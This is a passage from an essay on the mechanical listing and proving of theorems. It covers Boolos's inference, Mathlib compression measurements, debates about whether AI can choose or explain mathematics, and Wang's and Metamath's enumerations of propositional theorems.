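5. If x has D, so does x+1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. It obviously follows, since D starts at 1 and passes from each number to the next.

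The difficulty is the size of f(5, 5). The premises imply that f(1, x) = 2x and f(2, x) = 2ˣ. The values of f(3, 1), f(3, 2), f(3, 3) and f(3, 4) are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and each value after the first is 2 raised to the previous one. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below, and f(5, 5) is much larger still.

First-order logic allows general claims about individuals, here numbers, but not about sets or properties of them. The natural derivation reduces f(5, 5) to 1 plus an enormous number of ones, then applies premise 5 once for each added one. Boolos proved that no first-order derivation is much shorter. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, quotes the bound that every derivation in a standard first-order system has at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos.

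Second-order logic allows general claims about sets, and there the proof takes about a page. It uses two definitions. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and, for each number it contains, also contains the next one. N is the set of numbers that belong to every inductive set. The proof then runs as follows:

- By premises 4 and 5, the numbers with D form an inductive set, so everything in N has D.
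- N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
- Call x good if f(x, y) is in N for every y in N. The number 1 is good, because f(1, 1) is 2 and each further step adds 2, which never leads out of N.
- If x is good, so is x+1. By premise 1, f(x+1, 1) is 2, which is in N. If f(x+1, y) is in N, then by premise 3, f(x+1, y+1) is f(x, ·) applied to a member of N, and it is in N because x is good.
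- So the good numbers form an inductive set, and 5 is good. Therefore f(5, 5) is in N and has D.

The proof never calculates f(5, 5). Ketland divided the proof into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL verified each quickly.

A list of everything that follows from the five premises in first-order logic contains the conclusion, but no physical machine could reach it. A list of ZFC's theorems avoids this particular problem. ZFC also uses first-order logic, but its axioms are about sets, so one can define N and carry out the short proof in it. The example is therefore a reason to list theorems in a system that allows the definitions one needs, rather than in a weak one. But ZFC is itself weak compared with systems that have further axioms, and the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski argument applies to it too.

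Ketland's more ordinary example is that if 100 people in a room live in 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. The pigeonhole principle proves this in a few lines, but Ketland estimates that a proof mentioning only people and houses, and no numbers or sets, would probably run to more than 10⁸ symbols. That is too long to write by hand but would fit in a modest computer file, so the example is much weaker evidence than Boolos's about the limits of machines.

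### What Mathlib's names abbreviate

Boolos's proof is short because of its definitions. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression Is All You Need*, argue that the same is true of human mathematics in general, and that this separates it from the mass of other theorems. Their evidence comes from a version of Mathlib dated 17 October 2025, with nearly 464,000 definitions, lemmas and theorems. For each item they measured three things:

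- The wrapped length is the number of tokens (names and symbols) in the item as its author wrote it in Lean.
- The unwrapped length is the number of basic symbols left after one replaces every name by what it stands for, and does so again until only Lean's built-in notions remain. An item that cites X three times and Y once has three times the unwrapped length of X plus that of Y.
- The depth is the largest number of successive replacements needed to get down to the built-in notions.

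The depth reaches about 300. The median wrapped length stays between roughly 50 and 120 tokens at all depths, apart from some outliers among the deepest items. But the median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level, as it would if each theorem cited the one before it twice. One item about vector bundles has 7 tokens and an unwrapped length of 10⁴⁸. The longest, a theorem in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

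The figure of 10¹⁰⁴ measures how much longer the text would be if everything cited by name had to be written out in full. The algebraic geometry theorem does not need a proof of that many steps, because a proof in Lean can cite a lemma without copying it out.

### Place notation and strings

Aksenov and colleagues use two simplified models of a mathematical text to explain the pattern. In both, a text is a collection of basic symbols, and a "macro" is a new symbol that abbreviates a fixed collection. They ask how much a small set of macros can shorten the texts.

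In the first model (the free abelian monoid), the order of the symbols makes no difference, so with a single basic symbol a text is just a tally, and writing 999,999 takes 999,999 strokes. Place notation adds macros for 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. With the five macros from 10 to 100,000, the same number takes 54 symbols, nine of each macro and nine of the basic symbol. Every number below 10ᵏ takes at most 9k symbols, so adding one macro and allowing nine more symbols multiplies the range of numbers one can write by ten.

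In the second model (the free monoid), order matters and a text is a string, say of a's and b's. There are 2ʳ strings of length r. With a million macros and the two letters, there are about 1,000,002ˢ ways to write s symbols. To reach every string of length r, that number must be at least 2ʳ, so s must be at least about r/20. A million macros therefore shorten the worst strings, which are also the typical ones, by a factor of 20 at most. Aksenov and colleagues prove more generally that if the number of macros of each length grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, the macros shorten the worst strings by a constant factor at most. Doing much better requires exponentially many macros, more than anyone could remember.

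The models make different predictions for the named items in a library:

| | Unwrapped length as depth grows | Wrapped length as depth grows | Unwrapped length as wrapped length grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib (medians) | Exponential | Roughly flat | Exponential |
| Order ignored, powers of ten as macros | Exponential | Flat | No relation, as wrapped length is constant |
| Order matters, few macros | Almost no depth | Almost no depth | About equal |
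| Order matters, exponentially many macros | Exponential | Quadratic | Slower than exponential |

Mathlib looks most like place notation. From this, Aksenov and colleagues infer that human mathematics is a small part of all formal deductions. The number of possible deductions grows exponentially with length, as the number of strings does. The part that people find and value grows only like a power of the length, as the number of tallies does when there are several basic symbols. On this account, people work where definitions can greatly shorten deductions, and most other deductions have no structure that a definition could use.

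### How far the evidence supports the inference

The counting argument is enough to show that human mathematics is a tiny part of all theorems. The evidence is weaker for the claims that human mathematics grows at a different rate and that compressibility distinguishes it from other theorems.

For named items, the best model matches only two of the three relations found in Mathlib. Each power of ten in the model is ten copies of the previous one, so wrapped length is constant and cannot predict unwrapped length, whereas in Mathlib longer items unwrap to exponentially longer ones. Ordinary numbers such as 583, which have no names of their own, do show this relation, but their wrapped length increases with depth, and in Mathlib it hardly does. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that Mathlib is a mixture of the two kinds, but say they have not identified which of its items correspond to the powers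 of ten. When they counted only definitions as macros, there was little compression.

A worthless library can show the same pattern. Let T₁ be A∧A, let T₂ be T₁∧T₁, and so on. Every item has a wrapped length of three tokens, and the unwrapped length doubles with each level, roughly as it does in Mathlib. So a library that grows by layers will look compressible whether or not its contents are any good. Compressibility may be necessary for mathematics that people can use, but these measurements cannot show that it is sufficient.

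Mathlib is also an imperfect stand-in for human mathematics. Its contributors break long arguments into lemmas, which would keep the wrapped length flat whatever the subject. Mathematics that is hard to break up this way is harder to write down and less likely to be in the library, so the sample would be compressible partly because of how people chose it.

The claim that most other deductions resist compression depends on assumptions about complexity. The paper's example is statements of the form "no choice of true and false satisfies S". For a typical S, Aksenov and colleagues expect the shortest proof to be exponentially long, essentially a check of every choice, and they write that a radical shortening would contradict P ≠ NP. They need a somewhat stronger assumption, because P could differ from NP even if every such statement had a short proof, since short proofs might be hard to find.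 The subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT from autumn 2026 weakens the example further. If such an algorithm uses no randomness and finds no solution, the record of its run, together with a proof that the algorithm is correct, proves that there is none. For conditions of three letters, a proof would therefore not have to check every choice, though it could still be much too long for anyone to use.

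All these lengths depend on the choice of basic symbols and rules. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that translating between two formulations of a theory that prove the same things can lengthen proofs by more than any computable function. The measurements support the modest conclusion that the mathematics in Mathlib is enormously shorter with its definitions than without them.

### Searching with definitions

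That conclusion is also the best reply to the view that there are too many theorems to list. The number explodes when a machine lists theorems from the bare axioms alone. If the machine can use definitions and earlier theorems, the text it has to find is perhaps a hundred tokens long, even for a theorem that would be astronomically long with all of those written out in full.

Even with definitions, blind listing is infeasible. If each of 100 tokens could be any of Mathlib's 464,000 names, there would be about 10⁵⁶⁷ candidates. This count is crude, since most such strings are ungrammatical, but it shows that definitions solve only one of two problems. They make the target short enough for a search to reach, but something else has to choose among the candidates at each step.

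Boolos's inference is a direct test of how much definitions help. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave it to five automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs without human help. The provers worked in higher-order logic, which allows general claims about sets and properties. None could solve the problem as stated. The researchers then added two definitions by hand, one of "inductive set" and one of the property that f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set. With these, E found a proof in 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition in 85.7 and Leo-III in 231. With the two definitions combined into one, E needed about 0.2 seconds. People had to supply only the definitions, because the provers worked out the lemmas themselves, including the step from x to x+1.

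The way the provers search kept them from inventing the definitions. Logicians call a step in a proof a "cut" when it goes through an intermediate statement that need not occur in the problem or the conclusion. Most provers avoid cuts and build everything they try out of pieces of the problem, which keeps the number of options at each step manageable. If cuts were allowed without restriction, any formula in the language could be the next thing to try. But avoiding cuts also rules out the short proofs that depend on them. According to Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, today's provers still generally do not introduce the definitions that Boolos's problem needs. This is a limitation of one family of programs, and the 2022 paper already suggested that machine learning might help.

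For problems like Boolos's, a fixed procedure may be enough to find the useful definitions. Benzmüller and colleagues propose that whenever a problem defines a function step by step, as premises 1 to 3 do, a prover should automatically define the inductive sets and the property that the function's values belong to all of them. They had not yet implemented this, and it covers only one kind of definition. The general case is harder because the number of possible definitions explodes just as the number of theorems does. The proof checker, which rejects faulty proofs, also helps less here because it accepts any well-formed definition, however useless.

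One can still score a definition by how much it shortens the proofs in an existing library, and Aksenov and colleagues propose using this compression to guide AI systems that explore mathematics. They note that finding the best set of definitions takes a lot of computation, because it means searching through the possible ones. They leave open whether a machine could propose new definitions quickly enough for them to guide its exploration.

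## The view that proving is only part of a mathematician's work

A proof checker accepts useless definitions as well as good ones, so a prover that could invent good definitions would need judgment that the checker lacks. Many mathematicians think that judging what to define and what to prove is the larger part of their work. Many also hold that a proof is only a means to understanding.

These two claims are distinct, though people often conflate them. A machine might choose excellent theorems but prove them in ways nobody can follow, and a person might thoroughly understand many theorems that no one had any reason to choose. The claim about choice implies that a machine that only proves theorems would not identify which ones are worth having, while the claim about understanding implies that even having those theorems would not be enough.

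### Poincaré on useful combinations

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré opened *Science and Method* (1908) by remarking that a scientist with unlimited time would need only one instruction, to look and to look well. Nobody has time to see everything, so scientists and mathematicians have to choose. In a later chapter, which also appears in *The Foundations of Science*, Poincaré makes this choice the core of mathematical creation. Anyone can combine known mathematical objects in new ways, but the combinations are endless and most are of no interest. Poincaré writes that "Invention is discernment, choice," meaning that to create is to make the few useful combinations and not the others.

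Poincaré thought that mathematicians choose many of their ideas unconsciously. In his account, the mind goes on forming combinations automatically after a spell of deliberate work, and only those that appeal to a sense of elegance reach consciousness. His evidence was introspective. He noticed that when a sudden idea turned out to be false, it would nearly always have been elegant if true, so it had been selected for elegance rather than truth. One person's report is weak evidence about how minds work, but it distinguishes picking an idea from checking it, which are hard to tell apart in a finished theorem.

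Elsewhere in the book, Poincaré attacked the logicians' picture of mathematics by imagining a machine that takes in axioms and turns out theorems. He compared it to the legendary Chicago machine that takes in live pigs and turns out hams and sausages. On the logicians' picture, the mathematician, like the machine, does not need to know what the theorems mean. Poincaré objected that such a machine has no way to tell a useful combination from a useless one. Turing described a machine of this kind 28 years later.

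### Hardy on seriousness

Hardy (1940), in *A Mathematician's Apology*, tried to say what good choices have in common. A theorem is serious, on Hardy's account, if it connects significant ideas, whether or not it has any practical use. Hardy's models were the proof that there are infinitely many primes and the proof that no fraction equals the square root of 2. For contrast, Hardy gave two facts that belong in a puzzle column:

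- Leaving aside palindromes and numbers that end in 0, only two four-digit numbers are whole multiples of their own reversals. They are 8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089.
- Apart from 1, the only numbers equal to the sum of the cubes of their digits are 153, 370, 371 and 407.

Hardy's *A Mathematician's Apology* gives two facts about numbers. Leaving aside palindromes and numbers ending in 0, 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their reversals, and 153, 370, 371 and 407 are the only numbers greater than 1 that equal the sum of the cubes of their digits. Both are theorems, and a computer can prove either in a fraction of a second by trying every case. Hardy thought they had little appeal for a mathematician, because neither the facts nor their proofs can be generalized in any significant way.

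Hardy named generality and depth as the two qualities of a significant idea. The online magazine Plus explains generality as being useful in many different mathematical constructs. To explain depth, Hardy pictured mathematical ideas as lying in layers, each linked to those above and below it. The theorem about the square root of 2 is deeper than the one about primes because it needs the idea of an irrational number, which lies below that of a whole number. Depth differs from difficulty, since some deep theorems are now easy and some superficial ones are very hard to prove. Hardy admitted that neither quality is easy to define, and thought that recognising a significant idea takes years of familiarity with mathematics.

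I. Bernard Cohen's 1942 review, collected in MacTutor's *Reviews of G H Hardy's Apology*, singled out Hardy's comparison of mathematics with chess. For Hardy, chess and the theory of groups differ in seriousness, not in usefulness. A chess problem has a correct solution that anyone can check, so it is a kind of mathematics, but an unimportant kind.

### True but pointless

The argument from choice does not depend on Hardy's particular criteria. Being provable does not make a statement worth proving, because every good theorem has endless true but pointless variants. From the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, it follows that there are infinitely many primes other than 7, and infinitely many other than 11. It also follows that for every number n there is a prime greater than n + 17, and one greater than n + 18. A proof checker accepts all of these just as it accepts the original,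 so passing the check cannot distinguish the original from its variants.

Deleting any statement that follows easily from one already listed would remove the variants about 7 and 11, but not Hardy's four-digit numbers, which do not follow easily from anything famous. Keeping only statements that are hard to prove would also leave many theorems that nobody wants. For example, there are more than 10⁹⁹⁹ odd numbers with 1,000 digits, and finding out whether one chosen at random has an even number of prime factors may take an enormous computation, but nobody wants the resulting theorem.

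The list also doesn't help in finding the good theorems. A proof n symbols long appears around position kⁿ, where k is the size of the alphabet, and writing that position in base k takes about n digits. So specifying where the proof of a good theorem appears generally takes about as many symbols as writing out the proof.

This settles what a list and a proof checker can do by themselves. It does not show that no program could choose well.

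### Wos's Problem 31

In 1988, Larry Wos, one of the founders of automated reasoning, published a book of 33 open problems for the field. According to Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024), in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, Problem 31 is to identify which properties would allow a reasoning program "to find new and interesting theorems", as opposed to proving theorems that someone has already conjectured.

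Hardy's criteria of generality and depth may be enough for a mathematician who has spent years with the subject, but a program needs something it can calculate. Researchers have proposed scores such as the number of steps in a theorem's derivation or the number of symbols in its statement. Quaresma and colleagues call these scores speculative because nobody has validated them against expert judgment.

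Quaresma and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that Problem 31 has no purely algorithmic solution. By this theorem, if some programs' outputs have a property and others lack it, no general method can determine from a program's text whether its output has that property. Producing an interesting theorem is such a property. This much is right, and it follows from the halting problem. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P and, if P stops, prints Euclid's theorem about primes. The second program produces an interesting theorem exactly when P stops, so a general test for interesting output would also be a general test for stopping.

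They conclude from Rice's theorem that no deterministic program can be guaranteed to find interesting theorems, and that rules of thumb are the best available, but this doesn't follow. No general method can tell which programs will ever print "2 + 2 = 4" either, yet it is easy to write a program that prints it. Judging every possible program is much harder than judging theorems, or than writing one program that judges them well. A program could use any computable description of what makes a theorem worth having, and Rice's theorem gives no reason to think that no such description exists.

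### Whether taste can be learned

Poincaré doubted that a machine could choose for a different reason. He thought the rules for choosing were so delicate that they are "felt rather than formulated", and he could not imagine a sieve that applied them mechanically. This was a good argument in 1908, when a machine could only follow rules that its builder had formulated. It is much weaker now, because a trained model can pick up a regularity from examples without anyone stating the rule, as language models did with grammar. Mathematicians have left a large record of their choices in what they cite, name, teach and add to libraries. Hardy's remark about years of familiarity describes a person learning from the same sort of examples.

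Mathematical taste may follow, at least in part, a fairly simple pattern that could be learned. Measurements by Aksenov and colleagues suggest that people work where definitions shorten deductions enormously, and a program can calculate how much a definition shortens them. But a worthless library can also have this feature, so taste must involve something more.

Benjamin Collas, an arithmetic geometer at Kyoto University, objects that the record of past choices is the wrong thing to learn from. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) writes that a trained ranker optimises an existing proxy for quality, whereas mathematicians value a notion for what others can later build on it, which nobody knows at the time of ranking. This is a real difficulty, but mathematicians face it too when they back a new definition, and they rely on experience with earlier definitions to predict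 its future. One could train a model to make the same kind of prediction, for instance by showing it the mathematics of 1950 and rewarding it for predicting which notions were in heavy use by 1980.

The claim about choice is most plausible for definitions. Collas compares refuting a conjecture to pruning a branch, and says that the constructive half of the work is deciding which definitions are worth making and which objects deserve names. David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, gives a first-hand example in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). A theorem about Garside categories, a kind of algebraic structure, took only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries were in place, and even guessing its exact statement was straightforward. The hard part was to sense that something like it should hold, and to find a framework in which it was easy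 to express. One of the definitions later became the key to Bessis's solution of a classical problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups.

Collas wrote in August 2026 that no system yet chose definitions in this way, but conceded that nothing known rules it out. Even if machines did, Collas added, someone would still have to recognise which choices were good. This reply defends the claim only by changing it from one about making choices to one about approving them, and a machine that regularly chose well could presumably recognise good choices too. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect that mathematicians will still have to formulate and rank questions, but allow that AI may become better at this as well. They would still keep mathematicians because mathematics exists to expand human knowledge and understanding. So when challenged, people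 who argue from choice tend to fall back on the argument from understanding.

A program would count against the claim about choice if, without targets from people, it introduced definitions or questions that mathematicians took up and were still using years later, ideally without knowing at first where they came from. A steady supply of such cases would refute the claim, though a single one would be an anecdote. Solving famous problems does not count against the claim, however hard the problems are, because people chose them. The 1950 test would be quicker. If a model trained that way predicted no better than a count of recent citations, that would be some evidence for Collas.

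### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, gave the classic statement of the view that proving is only part of a mathematician's work in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. In a passage quoted by Collas, Thurston says that measuring progress in theorems is a bit like a mistake made by people new to computers, who would print out something like the first 10,000 primes and then find that the printout was not what they had wanted. The philosopher and mathematician Jeremy Avigad opens a survey of the subject, in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026), with an epigraph in which Thurston denies that mathematicians have "some abstract production quota" to meet and measures success by whether people come to think more clearly.

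Thurston's example of understanding is the derivative, which measures how fast a quantity changes. He lists seven ways to think of it: as a ratio of infinitely small changes, a set of rules for manipulating formulas, a formal definition in terms of limits, the slope of a tangent, a speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. He then jumps to number 37, which is in the language of modern geometry, and says there is no reason for the list to stop.

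A formal system needs only one definition of the derivative, since the other descriptions become theorems about it. But a student who knows only the formal definition may not realise that a speedometer shows a derivative. Understanding, in this sense, includes having several ways to think about a concept and knowing when each one helps, which a proof checker doesn't test.

Understanding has no settled definition. Michael Harris, a number theorist, wrote in Boston Review in June 2026 that recent philosophers variously take it to be a reconstruction of the plan behind a proof, a set of abilities, or a relation between a person and a part of mathematics. The abilities account is the easiest to test, because researchers can give people tasks and see whether they succeed.

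Thurston's early career is the main evidence that a field can gain theorems while losing understanding. As a graduate student, Thurston quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field, and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston thought good questions remained, and that people left because the papers relied on background few readers shared and because they wanted credit for theorems of their own. In later work, Thurston focused on publishing definitions and ways of thinking, and was slow to publish proofs, which left others room to contribute.

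Collas takes this as a warning about machines, which prove theorems much faster than Thurston did. It is a single case, told by a participant, and the part about credit concerns careers more than understanding. If mathematicians gave each other credit for explaining things, a rapid increase in theorems might do less damage. But the case shows that even without machines, a field can gain correct theorems and lose the people who understand them.

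### Litt's library

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, considered an extreme version of the idea in *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, a February 2026 essay named after Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that holds every possible book. Litt imagines that superintelligent AIs have filled a library with every possible proof, so a human visitor could read any of them but could never write a new one.

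Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that Litt thinks mathematicians in this library would be "unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work", wandering the shelves, reading proofs and digesting them. "My job wouldn't even change at all," Litt told Howlett, because the job is already to try to understand things. Litt's optimism rests on the view that the mathematical universe is vast and that the joy lies in exploring it, whether by reading a proof or by writing one, so it does not depend on machines being bad at mathematics. Litt also expects to be doing the best work of a lifetime in five years, using AI tools.

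How much the thought experiment shows depends on how the library is catalogued. If the books stood in the order the procedure listed them, finding a proof would be as hard as writing it, because the directions to a book would be as long as the book. Mathematicians would still have work to do, but for an uninteresting reason. The harder case for this view is a library with a librarian who hands over the right proof on request and answers questions about it. Visitors would then only have to decide what to ask and understand the answers.

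Litt would presumably still call reading and understanding machine-made proofs a mathematician's job. Others might not, because many mathematicians enjoy the struggle to find a proof as much as having understood it. A society that funds people to discover theorems may also be less willing to fund people to read them.

### When a theorem stops being evidence

The online commentary *The Fall of the Theorem Economy* sets out Bessis's explanation of why, if understanding was the aim all along, mathematicians gave their best jobs to those who proved the hardest theorems. Theorems are easy to judge, unlike concepts. People usually needed new concepts to solve a big conjecture, so a solution was evidence that its author had found some. Rewarding theorems was therefore a workable way to reward concepts.

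By finding an unnoticed connection between existing ideas, a machine can solve a problem that would have forced a person to invent something. Bessis calls the stock of such connections the Overhang, and thinks that language models, which have read far more than any person, are especially good at searching it. *Canonization and the Overhang* (2026), a software engineer's reply to Bessis, adds that this stock has to be maintained through what the mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls canonization, the reworking of one-off formal proofs into general, reusable definitions and lemmas. If only the first proof earns any status, people will have little reason to do that work, and later searches will have less to draw on.

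In April 2026, Bessis described a "nuclear scenario" in which an AI lab would, within a year, produce a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. According to Bessis (2026), in *Beyond the theorem economy*, Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof on 20 November, when Bessis had only just begun to expect one by 2027 or 2028. A correct proof would settle whether the hypothesis is true, but if Bessis is right, mathematicians would still have to read it to find out whether anyone has a new concept.

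According to Harris, mathematicians care about the Riemann hypothesis because there must be a reason why the primes do or don't follow some unexpected pattern. Harris calls such reasons the tokens of mathematical understanding. They may take the form of proofs, diagrams or definitions, but they count as mathematics only if people can share them freely, so Harris describes mathematics as a gift economy.

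Collas describes the same contrast as a loop. Mathematicians use their understanding to choose questions and definitions, and investigating these leaves a residue of theorems and proofs. People then read this residue, place it in context and teach it, which rebuilds understanding. Machines are now good at producing theorems and proofs. Collas concludes that if nobody reads and teaches them, more proofs will only widen the gap between what has been proved and what anyone understands.

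### People who need only the result

Many people who use mathematics do not want to understand it. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, argues in *Math after AI* (August 2026) that anyone who cares about applications cannot refuse discoveries made with AI. He was answering a call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". Harris goes further in one respect. He argues that computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis by calculation so thoroughly that, for commercial purposes, this was already as good as a proof, so businesses did not need the proof, let alone an explanation of it.

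The argument from understanding applies to only some purposes of mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch list four functions of mathematics: discovering truths about the universe, forming part of human culture, providing tools for applications, and developing people's minds. A machine that only delivered correct results could provide the tools, and perhaps the truths, but it could not contribute to culture or develop people's minds unless people learned something from it.

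Barak nevertheless wants to keep people in research, mainly because nobody can foresee which mathematics will turn out to be useful. Hardy wrote in 1940 that no one had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, or was likely to for many years. Both now have military uses, through cryptography and satellite navigation. Barak argues that because the uses of basic research take so long to appear, we could not tell any time soon whether artificial research communities were as good as human ones at choosing what to study. This is a reason for caution about letting machines make that choice, even for people who don't value understanding for its own sake.

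### Machines that explain

Barak also replies that machines may help people understand. General relativity and quantum mechanics took generations of brilliant people to develop, and universities now teach them to undergraduates, because good abstractions compress a great deal of work. Barak expects AI to compress its own findings in the same way. People may not follow every step of a proof, but nobody checks by hand that a computer has multiplied two large numbers correctly either. Avigad is similarly hopeful in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), and worries that the successes of theorem provers have obscured the other things AI could do for mathematics.

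The precedent is weaker than it looks because the people who made those abstractions needed them in order to think, and a system rewarded only for checked proofs does not. One could change the reward, for example by scoring an explanation on whether its readers can then solve new problems. Whether that would produce anything like a good textbook is an empirical question, and Barak offers a prediction but no data.

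Collas is less opposed to Barak than the language of residue suggests. Collas writes that a doctoral student can now use AI to test in an afternoon an idea that used to take months, which already contributes to understanding. Collas also stipulates that "understanding" means human understanding, so the claim that machines do not produce it is partly true by definition. Whether people can get it from machines remains an open question.

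The view that mathematics ought to serve human understanding is a value judgment, so no observation could refute it. But the argument also includes factual claims, such as that mathematicians want reasons even when they already have a correct proof. So far the evidence supports this claim. After OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, someone asked on the question site MathOverflow what the key new ideas were in one of them, and Collas reports that researchers were working to turn the model's account of it into mathematics that others could build on. If mathematicians stopped asking such questions and went on citing machine proofs that nobody had read, without feeling that anything was missing, Thurston would have been wrong about what they want.

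The other factual claim is that understanding spreads only if people go on doing research themselves. Researchers could test this by teaching one group a new area entirely through machine-generated proofs and explanations, while another group learns a comparable area from the mathematicians who developed it. Both groups would then extend the results, find planted errors and explain the subject to newcomers. If the first group did as well as the second over several years, people would still have to study mathematics to understand it, but they would not have to discover it themselves.

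## What exhaustive lists of theorems in logic contain

Researchers and hobbyists have made lists of theorems, mostly in propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". No part of mathematics is easier to list, because a computer can check whether any statement is a theorem by trying every combination of true and false for its letters. A truth table shows each combination in its own row, so a statement with n letters takes 2ⁿ rows. If applying a mechanical rule to a list can recover the theorems that people single out, it should work in propositional logic.

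The ordering method determines which theorems come early in a list. Hao Wang built statements up from formulas of a fixed length, contributors to Metamath order theorems by proof length, and Stephen Wolfram ordered them by statement size.

### Wang's programs

The logician Wang wrote three programs for an IBM 704 computer in the summer of 1958. Wang (1960) reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* that the first proved about 220 theorems from the opening five chapters of *Principia Mathematica* in 37 minutes, 34 of which were spent reading cards and printing. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist, running on a different computer, had proved 38 of the 52 theorems it tried. It took 12 minutes to prove "if not (P or Q), then not P", which Wang's program proved in about three seconds.

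Wang's program was fast because it did not list anything. It started from the statement and took it apart:

1. not (P or Q) ⇒ not P
2. ⇒ not P, P or Q
3. P ⇒ P or Q
4. P ⇒ P, Q

Each line means that if everything to the left of the arrow is true, then at least one thing to the right is true. The program finds the first logical word and removes it by a fixed rule. A "not X" on one side becomes X on the other, and "X or Y" on the right becomes the two entries X and Y. Line 4 has P on both sides, so it is always true, and so is line 1. If the program ends with a line where no letter appears on both sides, the statement is not a theorem.

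Like most modern provers, Wang's program avoids cuts, so it never has to guess an intermediate formula. The drawback is that some rules split a line in two, which can make proofs long. One theorem with three letters and 13 occurrences of "if and only if" had a proof of about 16,000 lines, which took the machine nearly half an hour, although the theorem's truth table has only eight rows.

Newell, Shaw and Simon had defended selective search partly by pointing out how slow the British Museum algorithm was. Wang replied that they had chosen "a particularly inefficient algorithm" for the comparison. His objection seems right for these theorems, but it supports decision methods rather than listing.

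Wang then asked whether a machine that can prove theorems can also select the theorems to prove. The second program worked as follows:

1. Write out every formula of exactly six symbols with the letters P, Q and R, such as (P and P) and Q. There are 651, of which 107 are theorems. All but 289 are copies of another formula with the letters renamed.
2. Take the formulas in pairs, A and B, and join them in four ways: "if A then B", "if B then A", "A or B" and "not both A and B". Skip pairs that only repeat another pair with renamed letters, and skip the combinations that are trivial because A or B is already a theorem or because A and B are the same.
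3. Test each result and keep the theorems.

The program formed and tested about 14,000 statements an hour and kept about 1,000 of them. A full run would have taken some 40 hours and tested half a million statements, which at that rate means about 36,000 theorems. Wang had hoped that rules against triviality would leave either the theorems people already found interesting or "a whole crowd of interesting new theorems". After a few hours there was so much output that Wang did not try to analyse it, and called the result disappointing. A sample in the paper includes these:

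- If (P and P) and Q, then (if P then P) and Q.
- If (P and P) and Q, then (P if and only if Q) and P.

Wang also worked out why there were so many theorems. With three letters, a truth table has eight rows, so a table filled in at random has a one in 256 chance of being true in every row. But each of the four ways of joining A and B amounts to an "or" ("if A then B" means "not A, or B"). An "or" of two random tables has a three in four chance of being true in a given row, and about a one in ten chance of being true in all eight. Wang's exclusions brought this down to one in 14. The machine found theorems at that rate mostly because of how it put statements together, and a statement's passing the test was very little information about it.

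Wang suggested more exclusions, but each one needs a person to look at the output and notice a new kind of triviality. He thought that choosing interesting theorems and useful definitions was harder to mechanise than proving theorems, and he expected machines to help mathematicians sooner by checking and filling in outlines of proofs.

The paper defines a theorem as "deep" if its statement is short but all its proofs are long, a criterion that a program could apply. Wang preferred this to counting how often a theorem recurs in machine-made proofs, because that count depends on which proofs the machine happened to print.

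### Condensed detachment

The Metamath lists start from the two axioms used earlier to prove p→p, together with a third, (¬p→¬q)→(q→p), where ¬ means "not". With modus ponens, these three axioms yield every theorem of propositional logic, once "and", "or" and "if and only if" are written in terms of → and ¬.

Listing the axioms' consequences is difficult because each axiom has infinitely many instances. Condensed detachment, a rule that the logician Carew Meredith devised in the 1950s, avoids this problem. Given proofs of A→B and C, the rule uses the least specific substitution that makes A and C identical and applies it to B. The result is the most general theorem that modus ponens can give from those two premises, so one never has to choose an instance. If no substitution makes A and C identical, the step is invalid.

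A proof then becomes a short code. The digits 1, 2 and 3 stand for the axioms, and D stands for one use of the rule, followed by the code for A→B and the code for C. The code for p→p is DD211, which one reads from the inside out:

- D21 applies Axiom 2 to Axiom 1. Axiom 2 begins with p→(q→r), and Axiom 1 in fresh letters is s→(t→s). The two match if p and r are both s and q is t. The rest of Axiom 2 then reads (s→t)→(s→s).
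- DD211 applies that result to Axiom 1 again, now written u→(v→u). The formula s→t matches it if s is u and t is v→u. What remains is u→u, which is p→p in another letter.

The five symbols correspond to the five lines of the earlier proof, three axioms and two uses of modus ponens. Because v can be anything, the code also covers the infinitely many variants of that proof. Every code has an odd number of symbols, since there is always one more axiom than there are D's.

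### Metamath's shortest proofs

Metamath keeps a collection of the shortest known codes for 196 theorems, 193 of them from *Principia Mathematica* according to xamidi, the user name under which Samiro Discher publishes software. To improve it, Discher (2022), in *My contribution to Metamath's mmsolitaire project*, searched all codes of up to 29 symbols on a home computer. The program kept a code only if no code of the same length or shorter proved the same theorem or a more general one. Some of the lengths, with familiar theorems that have a code of that length, are:

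| Symbols in the code | New theorems | Familiar theorems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | The axioms |
| 3 | 6 | |
| 5 | 12 | p→p |
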